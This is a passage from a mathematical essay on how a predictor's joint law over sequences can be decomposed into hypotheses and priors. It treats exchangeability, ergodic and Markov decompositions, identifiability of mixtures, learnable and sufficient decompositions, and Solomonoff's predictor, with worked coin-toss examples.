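Laplace's joint law is exchangeable however we decompose it, so its exchangeability doesn't rule out decomposing it into a single hypothesis, into low and high, or into individual sequences. Requiring each hypothesis to be exchangeable as well excludes most of the individual sequences, but still allows the single hypothesis and the low and high hypotheses.

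Berti and colleagues write that, for exchangeable data, choosing a predictor uniquely determines the prior. This is true in their setup, where the parameter ranges over distributions for a single outcome and the data are i.i.d. given the parameter. A forecaster whose hypotheses are "low" and "high" has the same predictor but a different prior.

One reason to prefer the coins is that their weights, like the weight of "high", are probabilities of claims about the tosses. Fortini and Petrone describe the prior as the probability law of the limiting frequencies. This is a reason to ask about long-run shares, but it doesn't show that the forecaster believes chance selected a coin's bias beforehand. Fortini and Petrone make a similar point about an urn of unknown composition, sampled with replacement. The mixture describes the draws as if chance had first picked the composition, when it is actually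 fixed but unknown.

### Simplexes

Some other classes of joint laws have the same kind of uniqueness, and which ones do depends on their geometry. The average of two exchangeable laws is again exchangeable, so the exchangeable laws form a convex set, like a filled-in triangle or square. Its corners, called extreme points, are the laws that are not averages of other laws in the set. *Some applications of Choquet's integral representation theorem to probability* states that the extreme points of the exchangeable laws are the i.i.d. laws. The law of fair coin tosses can still be written as an average of two hypotheses that bias the first toss in opposite directions, but neither hypothesis is exchangeable.

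Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners in exactly one way. This fails for a square, whose centre is halfway between each pair of opposite corners and so can be averaged from the corners in more than one way. A Choquet simplex is the general version of a triangle, and can have infinitely many dimensions. Zalgaller's *Choquet simplex* states that a compact convex set (under a mild technical condition, which holds here) is a simplex if and only if each of its points is the average of its extreme points under exactly one set of weights.

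A class of laws can also be a square, such as the class of all laws for two tosses that give probability 1/2 to the two results being equal. Its four corners are the laws "the first toss is a 1 and the second is fair", "the first is a 0 and the second is fair", and the same two with the tosses swapped. Two independent fair tosses lie at the centre, which is an equal mixture of the two corners that fix the first toss and also of the two that fix the second. Both mixtures use only extreme points, the laws that can't be split within the class, so using only such laws as hypotheses doesn't guarantee a unique mixture unless the class is also a simplex.

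The exchangeable laws form a simplex, and so does the class of all joint laws, whose extreme points are the individual sequences. The sequence model is therefore also unique in its own class. We can require even more symmetry than exchangeability. The law given by Laplace's rule doesn't change if we swap zeros and ones. If the hypotheses must have this symmetry too, the extreme points are pairs of coins with biases θ and 1 − θ, each equally likely to be the one tossed. Laplace's rule has a unique prior over these pairs. Under every pair, the first toss is a 1 with probability 1/2, so it gives no information about which pair is true, but after a 1 the predicted probability of another 1 still rises to 2/3.

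Symmetry therefore makes the mixture unique only after someone has chosen which symmetry the hypotheses must have. The less symmetry they must have, the finer they are, down to single sequences.

### Stationary processes and Markov chains

Exchangeability is a strong condition for most data, since the order of words in a text or of days in a weather record matters. A weaker condition is stationarity, under which the probability of any block of outcomes is the same wherever the block starts. The stationary laws also form a simplex, whose extreme points are the ergodic laws. As Al-Najjar and Shmaya explain, in almost every sequence from a stationary law each finite block has a long-run frequency, and these frequencies together identify the ergodic law that generated the sequence. Every stationary law is a unique mixture of ergodic laws, and this is the finest mixture whose hypotheses are all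 stationary. For an exchangeable law, it is the mixture of coins.

An ergodic hypothesis can still contain uncertainty that looks like ignorance. Suppose a process is equally likely to produce 0, 1, 0, 1, … or 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so that the first outcome reveals all the others. The process is stationary, but neither sequence is stationary on its own, because its first and second values differ. The ergodic decomposition therefore has only one hypothesis, and the forecaster's doubt about the first outcome counts as chance.

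Al-Najjar and Shmaya also give a richer example. A hidden state of the economy, good or bad, persists from one period to the next with probability p, and the observed signal matches it with probability q, both between 1/2 and 1. An agent who doesn't know p and q has a stationary belief, and the ergodic hypotheses are the pairs (p, q). Under each of them, the prediction can depend on the whole past. (Whether the agent comes to predict as if told p and q is a separate question.)

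Between coins and general stationary laws are the Markov chains, in which the probability of the next outcome depends only on the current one. Suppose a sequence starts with a 1, and a forecaster uses Laplace's rule twice, once for the outcomes that follow a 1 and once for those that follow a 0. The sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 then has probability

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12

and 1, 0, 1, 1 has the same probability. Both contain one step from 1 to 1, one from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1. The order does matter in general, because 1, 0, 1, 0 has probability 1/6 and 1, 1, 0, 0 only 1/12. The joint law depends only on the first outcome and the number of steps of each kind. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call this partial exchangeability. They prove that a recurrent process, one that is certain to keep returning to its starting state, is a mixture of Markov chains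 if and only if it is partially exchangeable. In the example, the prior makes the two unknown chances, of a 1 after a 1 and of a 1 after a 0, independent and uniform.

Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002) derive the theorem in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains* by a route that de Finetti had suggested. For each state, they list where the process went after its first visit, its second, and so on. The process is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains if and only if reordering the entries within these lists leaves their joint probability unchanged. Each list then behaves like the tosses of a coin (or a die, if there are more than two states), although the prior may link the biases for different states.

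They also show why the theorem needs recurrence. A process starts in state 0 and follows one of two paths with equal probability, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, … or 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, …. Both paths contain the same steps in a different order, so the process is partially exchangeable. But a Markov chain that can go from 0 to 2 could do so on its first step. This process never does, so no mixture of Markov chains produces it.

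If a Markov chain starts at 1 and always stays there, its chance of leaving 0 has no effect on the outcomes. Fortini and colleagues point out that a prior over tables of transition probabilities is therefore not unique if it gives such a chain positive weight. They restore uniqueness by adding a dummy state and a convention that every unreachable state leads there. If hypotheses are defined as distributions over sequences, tables that differ only in the transition probabilities of unreachable states describe the same hypothesis, so only its label is ambiguous.

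### A known list of hypotheses

If we have a finite list of hypotheses, we can test uniqueness without assuming any symmetry. The joint law determines the weights if and only if the hypotheses are linearly independent (Tallis and Chesson, 1982, *Identifiability of Mixtures*). Linear independence means that a linear combination of the hypotheses is zero for every sequence only if all its coefficients are zero.

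If two different sets of weights give the same law, their differences are the coefficients, not all zero, of a linear combination of the hypotheses that equals zero. Conversely, suppose such a combination exists. Each hypothesis has total probability 1, so the positive and negative coefficients have the same total in absolute value. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by that total gives two different sets of weights with the same law.

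One of three coins, with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, is chosen and tossed once. An equal mixture of the first and third coins gives a 1 with probability 1/2, as the fair coin does, so the weights on the coins are not identified. With two tosses of the chosen coin, the probability of two ones is 1/4 under the fair coin but (1/16 + 9/16)/2 = 5/16 under the mixture. The three coins' distributions over two tosses are linearly independent, so the weights are identified. For example, if P(1) = 1/2 and P(1, 1) = 9/32, the weights must be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

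The same equations can also show that a list is wrong. Laplace's rule gives P(1) = 1/2 and P(1, 1) = 1/3. Solving for the weights then gives −1/3 for the fair coin, so no prior on these three coins can match those two probabilities.

Tallis and Chesson note that an experiment with k possible outcomes can identify the weights on at most k hypotheses. In n coin tosses, only the number of ones matters, and it can take n + 1 values, so the tosses can identify the weights on at most n + 1 coins of known bias.

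More tosses are needed when the biases are unknown. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) finds how many draws are required when all the draws in a group come from the same hypothesis. For m coins, 2m − 1 tosses distinguish the mixture from every other mixture of at most m coins. This equals the number of unknowns, which are m biases and m − 1 free weights. Fewer draws can be enough when outcomes have more possible values. If the m distributions of a single outcome are linearly independent, three draws are enough for any m.

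Statisticians often start from a whole family of distributions instead of a list, and mix finitely many members. Yakowitz and Spragins proved in 1968 that such mixtures are identified, apart from the order of their components, if and only if every finite selection from the family is linearly independent. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) builds on this theorem.

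Some mixtures are identifiable only when limited to finitely many members. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proves that finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable, although unrestricted mixtures are not. For example, a normal distribution with variance 2 is also a mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 whose means follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Yakowitz, in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, reports that finite mixtures are identifiable for the Poisson family but not for the binomial family, which describes the number of ones in a fixed number of tosses.

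### When the tosses run out

The binomial case matters for any predictor with a limited context. De Finetti's theorem uses all the moments of the prior, but the joint law of n tosses depends only on the first n moments, which many priors can share.

A prior with equal weights on two coins of biases (1 ± 1/√3)/2, about 0.2113 and 0.7887, has first three moments 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The uniform prior has the same three moments, so both priors give every sequence of up to three tosses the same probability. The fourth moment is 7/36 for the two-coin prior and 1/5 for the uniform prior. After three ones, the probability of another is 7/9 under the two-coin prior and 4/5 under the uniform prior, which gives Laplace's rule.

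Adding a third coin can extend the match with the uniform prior to five tosses, if the biases are 0.1127, 0.5 and 0.8873 and their weights are 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. In general, m well-chosen biases with suitable weights match the prior for 2m − 1 tosses. These biases are the points Carl Friedrich Gauss found for approximating integrals, and they work here because the probability of a sequence is the integral of a polynomial.

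| Ones in a row so far | Uniform prior | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.786 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.788 | 0.855 |
| Limit of a long run | 1 | 0.789 | 0.887 |

A finite context therefore does not determine the prior, even if we know every prediction within it exactly and allow only i.i.d. hypotheses. A network that follows Laplace's rule exactly for up to five tosses might have a uniform prior over all coins or a prior on only three. The choice matters little for the next toss but a lot after a long run of 1s, when the probability of another 1 approaches 1 under the uniform prior but never exceeds 0.887 under the three-coin prior.

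Kovtun, Akushevich and Yashin (2014), in *On identifiability of mixtures of independent distribution laws*, prove that with finitely many variables the prior is never identifiable, although some quantities that depend on it are. Their result is for a wider class of hypotheses, in which the outcomes are independent but each can have its own distribution. If the outcomes must also share one distribution, there are exceptions. For example, when P(1) = 1/2 and P(1, 1) = 1/4, the bias has zero variance under the prior, so the prior must give all its weight to the fair coin. More generally, the predictive distribution over 2m tosses is enough to distinguish a prior on m coins from all other priors. No finite number of tosses is enough for the uniform prior, because it spreads its weight over infinitely many coins.

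We can still learn a good deal about the prior from a long context. The uniform prior gives the biases between 1/4 and 3/4 a weight of 0.5. The two coins give that range no weight, but the three coins give it 0.44. The convergence result that Kirsch uses implies that as priors match more moments of the uniform prior, the weight they give any fixed range approaches the weight the uniform prior gives it. Longer contexts therefore limit the disagreement between priors to finer detail.

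### Exchangeable draws without a coin

With finitely many outcomes, the mixture may not be unique, and it may not even exist. If an urn holds one white and one black ball and we draw both without replacement, white then black and black then white each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coins can produce them. Two whites have probability zero, so every coin with positive weight would need a zero chance of white, and then the first draw could never be white.

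The sequence also can't be extended to a third draw and stay exchangeable. If it could, any two of the three draws would be certain to differ in colour, but with only two colours, two of the three must match. De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite exchangeable sequence because this rules out such cases.

For a fixed number of draws, the extreme points of the exchangeable laws are instead urns of known composition, emptied without replacement. Given the total number of ones, exchangeability makes every order equally likely, as it is when such an urn is emptied. Each urn's weight is the probability of its total number of ones, so the decomposition is unique. For four tosses under Laplace's rule, it consists of the five urns of Prevost and L'Huilier, each with weight 1/5. Even for two draws, the urn with one white and one black ball is an extreme point.

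Coins are a good approximation when the draws are a small part of a longer exchangeable sequence, because drawing with or without replacement then makes little difference. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) proves that the first k of n exchangeable outcomes, each with c possible values, are within 2ck/n of some mixture of i.i.d. laws in variation distance, which measures how much two distributions can differ in the probability of an event. For the first 10 of 4,000 coin tosses, this bound is 0.01. For both draws from the two-ball urn it is 4, which is no restriction. Zaman's *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (1986) proves similarly that a short stretch of a long, stationary and partially exchangeable sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

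## Hypotheses that can be learned and that suffice for prediction

Symmetry singles out the coins behind Laplace's rule only if we require every hypothesis to be i.i.d. In *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999) replace that requirement with two requirements about learning. First, anyone who watches the data for long enough should come to predict as well as someone who knows the true hypothesis, which keeps the hypotheses from being too fine. Second, early data should not help someone who knows the true hypothesis to forecast the far future, which keeps the hypotheses from being too coarse.

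### The two conditions

Take two forecasters who both know the joint law P. The observer knows nothing else, while the insider also knows which hypothesis Q is true. P merges with Q if the gap between their predictions for the next outcome x shrinks to zero:

|P(x | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(x | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞

This must hold on every sequence that Q generates, except for a set with probability zero under Q. A decomposition is learnable if P merges with every hypothesis in it, except perhaps some with a total prior weight of zero.

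David Blackwell and Lester Dubins introduced a stronger notion of merging in 1962. It requires the two forecasters to come to agree about all future events, including those that concern the entire infinite future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no predictor can merge with every coin in this sense. For example, if a coin has bias θ, the long-run share of ones is exactly θ with probability 1, but under a uniform prior that event has probability zero after any number of tosses. Al-Najjar and Shmaya add that decision makers who discount the future, or who care about a fixed number of periods, don't need so much agreement.

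The strong notion does give a quick test for learnability, though. Blackwell and Dubins proved that P merges strongly with Q if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Any hypothesis with positive prior weight meets this condition, so a decomposition into finitely or countably many hypotheses, each with positive weight, is always learnable. Learnability can fail only when the prior spreads weight over a continuum.

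The second condition concerns each hypothesis separately. Q is sufficient for prediction if, for every date t and almost every sequence under Q,

max |Q(A | x₁, …, x_t) − Q(A)| → 0 as n → ∞

where the maximum (strictly, the supremum) is over all events A that depend only on outcomes at least n steps after t. In their 1997 working paper, Jackson and colleagues say that such a hypothesis "follows a pattern", and that a decomposition made of them "provides patterns".

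The condition allows short-term dependence. For example, suppose a Markov chain with two outcomes repeats its last outcome with probability 2/3. The probability that the outcome n steps ahead equals the current one is 1/2 + (1/2)(1/3)ⁿ, which is 2/3 for the next outcome but only 0.502 five steps ahead. Someone who knows the chain but not its history will therefore predict the next outcome less well than someone who has seen the history, but will predict the hundredth almost equally well.

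### The conditions applied to Laplace's rule

The coins meet both conditions. An insider who knows the bias θ always predicts heads with probability θ, and the observer's prediction, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, approaches θ by the law of large numbers. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the two predictions typically differ by about 0.05. The coins also suffice for prediction, because the tosses of a coin with known bias are independent.

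The individual sequences are sufficient but not learnable. An insider who knows the sequence is already certain of every later toss, so earlier tosses give no further information about it. But the observer's prediction settles near θ, while the insider's is always 0 or 1. The average gap is about 2θ(1 − θ), or 1/2 for a fair coin, and it doesn't shrink with more data.

The single hypothesis is trivially learnable, because there is nothing for the insider to know. But it does not suffice for prediction, because under Laplace's rule ten ones in a row raise the probability that the millionth toss lands 1 from 1/2 to 11/12. The increase is the same for every toss after the tenth, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

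Low and high can also be learned, since each has weight 1/2, but they do not suffice for prediction. Under high, a first toss of 1 raises the probability of a 1 on the millionth toss from 3/4 to 7/9. Splitting high into narrower hypotheses does not solve this, because as long as a hypothesis leaves the long-run share of ones uncertain, early tosses give information about that share and therefore about later tosses, however distant.

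### The tail decomposition

The long-run share of ones is the standard example of a quantity that no finite number of tosses can determine. A tail event is an event whose occurrence doesn't change if we alter finitely many outcomes. For example, "the long-run share exceeds 1/2" is a tail event, but "the first toss lands 1" is not. The tail field is the collection of all tail events.

A hypothesis is sufficient for prediction exactly when it gives every tail event probability 0 or 1. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose a hypothesis gives some tail event a probability strictly between 0 and 1. That probability must move towards 0 or 1 as data come in. Since the event depends only on outcomes after any given date, however late, the early data continue to affect predictions about the far future.

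This suggests that we can build sufficient hypotheses from any joint law by conditioning it, for each sequence, on all the tail events that occur. With Laplace's rule, the tail events determine the long-run share θ and, up to events of probability zero, nothing else, so the result is the coin with bias θ. For the process that is equally likely to produce 0, 1, 0, 1, … or 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the tail decomposition has two hypotheses, one for each sequence. The ergodic decomposition has only one, which isn't sufficient for prediction because the first outcome determines all the rest.

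The construction assumes that conditioning on a collection of facts makes those facts certain. This can fail if no countable list of events generates the collection, and the tail field has no such list in general. Al-Najjar and Shmaya point out that the 1999 proof did not justify this assumption. Patrizia Berti and Pietro Rigo proved in 2007 that it holds for the tail field.

The component that produced the data also matters to learning theorists. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* uses "learnable" in a different sense, about whether a rule's errors on past data are a good guide to its overall error rate. It notes that a mixture of learnable processes need not be learnable. In the mixture of coins behind Laplace's rule, for example, always guessing 1 is wrong half the time on average, but the errors on one long sequence show only the error rate for the coin that produced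 that sequence. The paper therefore proposes measuring error relative to the component behind the observed sequence.

### A process that keeps bringing in new coins

The tail decomposition always exists and its hypotheses are always sufficient for prediction, but it may not be learnable. An example from Jackson and colleagues has infinitely many coins with independently chosen biases. The first coin determines the outcomes at dates 1, 4, 27, 256 and so on. The second determines the outcomes at the first, fourth, 27th and so on of the remaining dates, and the same rule assigns dates to every later coin. Each coin is used infinitely many times, at longer and longer intervals.

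Every coin is tossed infinitely often, so the tail events determine its bias, and a sufficient hypothesis must specify the biases of all the coins. But there is always another coin that the observer hasn't seen. If the biases are uniformly distributed, the observer predicts 1/2 for a new coin's first toss, while the insider, who knows the biases, predicts the coin's bias, so their predictions differ by 1/4 on average. Every decomposition into sufficient hypotheses has this problem, so none is learnable.

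If each coin appeared only once, the process would have the same joint distribution as flips of a fair coin, and a single hypothesis would meet both conditions.

To exclude such cases, Jackson and colleagues assume asymptotic mixing. Let W be the result in a window of fixed length, and compare its probability with and without the next outcome:

P(W | x₁, …, x_t, x_{t+1}) / P(W | x₁, …, x_t)

A process is asymptotically mixing if, for every tolerance δ and almost every sequence, there is a date T after which this ratio always comes within δ of 1 as the window moves into the far future. The definition allows early outcomes, but not late ones, to have permanent effects. Under Laplace's rule, a first toss of 1 multiplies the probability of a 1 on any far-off toss by 4/3. After 50 ones in 100 tosses, another 1 multiplies it by only 1.01. In the process with new coins, every new coin's first toss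 can multiply the probability of a 1 on its later tosses by 4/3, so no such T exists.

Jackson and colleagues report that all mixtures of Markov chains are asymptotically mixing. The course of a repeated game is also asymptotically mixing if every player uses a finite automaton, a strategy with finite memory. Part of their motivation was that this lets a theorist derive an opponent's possible "types" from the player's beliefs instead of assuming a list of them.

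### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has two parts. First, if a process is asymptotically mixing, its tail decomposition is learnable and sufficient for prediction. Second, any two decompositions with both properties are asymptotically equivalent.

The second part doesn't guarantee strict uniqueness. The earlier example split a fair coin into two hypotheses. The first toss has bias 2/3 under one and 1/3 under the other, and all later tosses are fair under both. Both hypotheses are sufficient, and the split is learnable because the insider's advantage ends after one toss. A single fair-coin hypothesis also meets the conditions.

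Jackson and colleagues therefore ignore differences that fade over time. They define the asymptotic distance between two hypotheses as the largest difference in probability, for events in a window of fixed length, that persists however far ahead the window lies. Two decompositions are asymptotically equivalent if, for every law and every ε, they give the same total weight to the hypotheses within distance ε of that law. Both decompositions of the fair coin are equivalent in this sense, because they put all their weight on hypotheses at distance zero from the fair coin.

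Some decompositions satisfy the relation but fail the conditions. Suppose a hypothesis about a fair coin specifies whether the tosses match in each of infinitely many pairs of dates, with the gap between the two dates growing without bound from pair to pair. A window of fixed length that starts late enough never contains both tosses of a pair, so every such hypothesis is at distance zero from the fair coin. But the insider can predict the second toss of each pair and the observer can't, so the decomposition isn't learnable.

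The proof that the tail decomposition is learnable approximates knowledge of the tail events with far-off data. Suppose an observer could also see every outcome from some distant date onwards. As that date moves further into the future, this extra information shrinks to the tail events, and a martingale convergence theorem implies that the observer's predictions approach those made knowing the tail events. A long enough window of outcomes starting at that date gives nearly the same information as all of them. Asymptotic mixing implies that, after enough data, far-off windows barely change the prediction for the next outcome, so knowing the tail events barely changes it either.

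For Laplace's rule, uniqueness has a short proof. Let Q be any hypothesis in a learnable decomposition into sufficient hypotheses. Q gives every tail event probability 0 or 1, so it gives probability 1 to some long-run share θ of 1s. The observer's predictions approach θ, and by learnability Q's predictions do too. Before any data, Q's probability for a 1 on a distant toss is the average of its predictions just before that toss, so this probability also approaches θ. The same reasoning works for windows of several tosses. Q is therefore at distance zero from a coin with bias θ, and the joint law determines the distribution of θ.

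The general proof in the 1997 working paper uses a lemma that isn't always true. According to the lemma, two forecasters who come to agree about the next outcome also come to agree about windows of fixed length, however far ahead. But a forecaster could follow Laplace's rule as long as only ones appear and expect only zeros after the first zero. In an endless run of ones, this forecaster's probability of another 1 is (t + 1)/(t + 2), which approaches the prediction of a coin that always lands 1. The probability of a 1 on the toss n steps ahead, however, is (t + 1)/(t + n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows.

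Uniqueness can fail as a result. Suppose the tosses come in independent blocks. In block k, a coin with bias 1/2 + 1/(4k) or 1/2 − 1/(4k), chosen with equal probability, is tossed k³ times. One last toss then lands 1 if the bias was the higher one and 0 if it was the lower. This process is learnable and sufficient as a single hypothesis. We can also use a separate hypothesis for every list of biases. These hypotheses are sufficient, since the tosses are independent once the list is known. They are also learnable by the definition above, because the biases get closer to 1/2 and the observer can almost always tell which one is in use before the last toss of a long block. But the two decompositions never agree about distant blocks, because the single hypothesis gives a 1 on the last toss of each block probability 1/2, while each finer hypothesis gives it probability 0 or 1.

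If learnability instead required agreement about windows at every distance, the finer decomposition would fail and the uniqueness argument would work. But the existence proof would no longer be sufficient, because it establishes agreement only about the next outcome.

### The converse

Jackson and colleagues proved in 1997 that the tail decomposition is learnable if and only if a slightly weaker mixing condition holds. They left open whether some other decomposition could be both learnable and sufficient for prediction when that condition fails. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe the published version, from 1999, as characterizing the processes that have such a decomposition, and they call these processes "asymptotically reverse mixing". If that description is accurate, the published version settled the question, although in its abstract Jackson and colleagues claim only that mixing is enough.

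If learnability is defined by the next outcome, no other decomposition can succeed where the tail decomposition fails. Suppose some decomposition meets both conditions. Each of its hypotheses gives every tail event probability 0 or 1, so an insider who knows the hypothesis also knows the tail events. Someone who knows only the tail events predicts with an average of the insider's possible predictions. If all of these approach the observer's prediction, so does their average. The tail decomposition is therefore also learnable, and the weaker mixing condition must hold.

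By the same argument, every decomposition into sufficient hypotheses contains at least as much information as the tail events. The tail decomposition is therefore the coarsest one that meets both conditions, even when it is not the only one. In the example with blocks, it consists of the single hypothesis.

### Predicting without identifying

An observer can learn to predict as well as an insider without learning what the insider knows. Suppose we duplicate a hypothesis and only the insider knows which copy is true. The copies make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change and the observer never learns which is true. The decomposition is still learnable because this knowledge wouldn't improve predictions of the outcomes. It can still help predict something else, such as the state of a lamp in the next room, but neither learnability nor sufficiency for predicting the outcomes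 helps the observer with that.

Statisticians call a decomposition consistent if the posterior converges to the true hypothesis. Conversely, a decomposition can be consistent without improving the observer's predictions. Take a fair coin, with the individual sequences as hypotheses, and read each sequence as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. After n tosses, the posterior is uniform on an interval of width 1/2ⁿ around the true number, so it converges to the truth. But the observer's probability of heads on the next toss is always 1/2. A theorem of Joseph Doob guarantees consistency whenever the full sequence of outcomes determines the hypothesis. This requirement is weak, and as the coin example shows, meeting it guarantees little about prediction.

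Jackson and colleagues suggest adding consistency to their two conditions to remove redundant copies. This would work, and it would also exclude the split with first-toss biases of 2/3 and 1/3, because the posterior weights there stop changing after one toss and never settle on the true half. It would still allow a split into "the first toss lands 1" and "the first toss lands 0", because the first toss reveals which is true.

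### Stationary processes and the war example

Some stationary processes are not asymptotically mixing. In *Learning the fundamentals in a stationary environment*, Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2018) prove the weaker result that the ergodic decomposition of every stationary process is weakly learnable. This means the gap between the observer's and the insider's predictions shrinks to zero if we ignore a set of dates whose share of all dates tends to zero.

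Their example shows why we have to ignore some dates. In every period, a war breaks out with probability 1/2. If there is peace, the economy is good or bad depending only on the number of peaceful periods since the last war. The agent doesn't know which numbers go with a good economy, and considers good and bad equally likely for each number, independently of the other numbers.

Once the agent has seen a fourth peaceful period in a row, they know what the economy does in every fourth peaceful period. But eventually peace lasts longer than ever before. The agent then gives probability 1/2 to war and 1/4 each to a good and a bad economy, while the insider gives 1/2 to war and 1/2 to the correct state of the economy. This happens infinitely often, so the decomposition isn't learnable, but it happens less and less frequently. In a million periods, the longest peace typically lasts about 19 periods,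 and the agent faces each new length about twice on average before learning the state of the economy at that length, so their forecasts differ by up to 1/4 on roughly 40 dates.

Even weak learning is not obviously possible, because the insider's prediction after n outcomes is the probability of a block of n + 1 outcomes divided by that of a block of n, and the observer has seen only one block of length n. Al-Najjar and Shmaya solve this problem by extending the process into an infinite past. Predictions from the last n outcomes converge to predictions from the whole past as n grows. By stationarity, an observer's errors at successive dates behave like these shrinking errors, and an ergodic theorem implies that their average tends to zero. The infinite past already determines all the long-run frequencies, so someone who knows it gains nothing from also knowing the ergodic hypothesis. The observer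 and the insider therefore both come to predict, at most dates, like someone who knows the entire past, which makes their predictions close to each other.

Weak learning is enough for many decisions. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that if payoffs in each period lie between 0 and 1, an agent who learns weakly gets an average payoff as close as we like to the best possible over a long enough horizon. The bound on payoffs matters because an agent with most of their money at stake on the rare dates when their predictions are inaccurate would not have this guarantee.

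The same method shows that the tail decomposition of a stationary process is also weakly learnable if there are finitely many possible outcomes. With infinitely many, each outcome can contain a record of all earlier ones. The tail events then determine the whole sequence, and the observer's predictions can never match those of an insider who knows the sequence.

If hypotheses need only be weakly learnable, learning no longer limits how fine they can be. Take a fair coin, and let each hypothesis fix the tosses at dates 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, while all other tosses stay fair. These hypotheses are sufficient for prediction, and they are weakly learnable because only 1,000 of the first million dates are squares. But their predictions for the square dates never converge to those of the single fair coin. The ergodic decomposition is unique because its hypotheses are required to be ergodic, which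 is again a choice of symmetry.

### Nothing about a finite stretch

Both conditions concern limits, so they don't restrict the probabilities that hypotheses assign to any finite number of outcomes. For example, we can split every coin in Laplace's model into hypotheses that fix the first million tosses and give later tosses the coin's probabilities. The resulting decomposition is learnable and sufficient, although it is the same as the sequence model for the first million tosses. Al-Najjar and Shmaya's result has the same limitation.

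The conditions also set no limit on how long learning takes. Suppose one hypothesis is a fair coin, and another is a coin that is fair for a million tosses and then always lands 1. With positive weight on both, the decomposition is learnable, but the first million tosses give no evidence either way. *Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) addresses this with a test in which an expert whose theory has such a decomposition must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, but an uninformed expert cannot pass by forecasting strategically.

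The limitation is most severe for sequences that end. If every text from a language model ends and is followed by endless blanks, then every hypothesis predicts blanks in the far future. The observer knows this once the text ends. The single hypothesis, the individual texts and every decomposition in between are therefore learnable, sufficient for prediction and asymptotically equivalent.

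## Solomonoff's predictor and the appeal to simplicity

The length of a model's description doesn't depend on whether the data ever end, so simplicity might let us choose between decompositions where learnability can't. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known predictor associated with this idea. Its two standard definitions give it very different hypotheses.

### Random programs

The first definition uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads a stream of input bits, writes a stream of output bits and never erases what it has written. A universal monotone machine can imitate any other if the input starts with a code for that machine. Solomonoff's predictor gives each sequence s the probability that a universal machine's output begins with s when the input bits are tosses of a fair coin:

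M(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum is over the inputs p that are just long enough to make the machine write s, and |p| is the length of p in bits.

Suppose the instruction "write ones forever" takes 20 bits and "copy the rest of the input" takes 15. The first adds 2⁻²⁰ to the probability of every run of ones, however long. The second adds 2⁻¹⁵ × 2⁻ⁿ to every sequence of n bits, because the rest of the input must match it. After 25 ones, the first contribution is about a million times the second, so the predictor strongly expects another 1.

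In this definition, chance affects only the input, which determines the output. Each infinite input gives one deterministic hypothesis, and the coin flips that supply the input bits define the prior. If we merge all inputs that produce the same output, we get the sequence model again, with M as the prior over outputs.

### A mixture of semimeasures

Some inputs make the machine stop writing, for instance by sending it into an endless silent calculation. M(s0) and M(s1) can therefore add up to less than M(s). A function that gives the empty sequence a value of at most 1 and satisfies

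M(s0) + M(s1) ≤ M(s)

for every s is called a semimeasure. Strictly, it becomes a predictor in the sense used so far only if "the sequence stops here" counts as a further outcome.

M is also lower-semicomputable, which means that a program can produce a rising sequence of fractions that converges to M(s). The program tries more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds 2^(−|p|) whenever it finds a new p that writes s. We can never tell how close the total is to M(s), because there may be more such p that the program hasn't found yet.

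Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the second definition. List all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, … and average them:

ξ(s) = w₁ν₁(s) + w₂ν₂(s) + …

The weights are positive, add up to at most 1 and are lower-semicomputable. The list includes every computable sequence, the fair coin, every other coin with a computable bias, the hypotheses "low" and "high", and Laplace's rule itself. Under most of these hypotheses, the next outcome is random.

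### The same class of predictors

Researchers had long known that the two definitions agree up to constant factors. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proved that the two definitions give exactly the same class of predictors, apart from the value at the empty sequence.

One direction of the proof merges hypotheses. Sort the inputs to the universal machine by the code they start with. If the code for machine i is cᵢ, a random input starts with it with probability 2^(−|cᵢ|), and the bits after it are still fair coin tosses, which machine i reads as its own input. Therefore

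M(s) = Σ 2^(−|cᵢ|) νᵢ(s)

where νᵢ is the output distribution of machine i on random bits. Every lower-semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some machine, so this is a mixture of Levin's kind. All the inputs that start with "copy the rest", for example, merge into a single hypothesis, the fair coin.

The other direction turns weights into codes. If a hypothesis has weight 5/8, which is 1/2 + 1/8, its machine gets one code of one bit and another of three bits. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the codes can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. The machine that reads these codes has the given mixture as its output distribution.

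Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, points out a gap in this second half. Different machines can have the same output distribution, so a list that covers every semimeasure may still omit some machines, and the machine built from it might not be universal. Assigning any universal machine to the entry for its own output distribution fixes this.

So M doesn't determine whether its hypotheses are deterministic programs or mostly leave the next outcome to chance.

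### A mixture that contains itself

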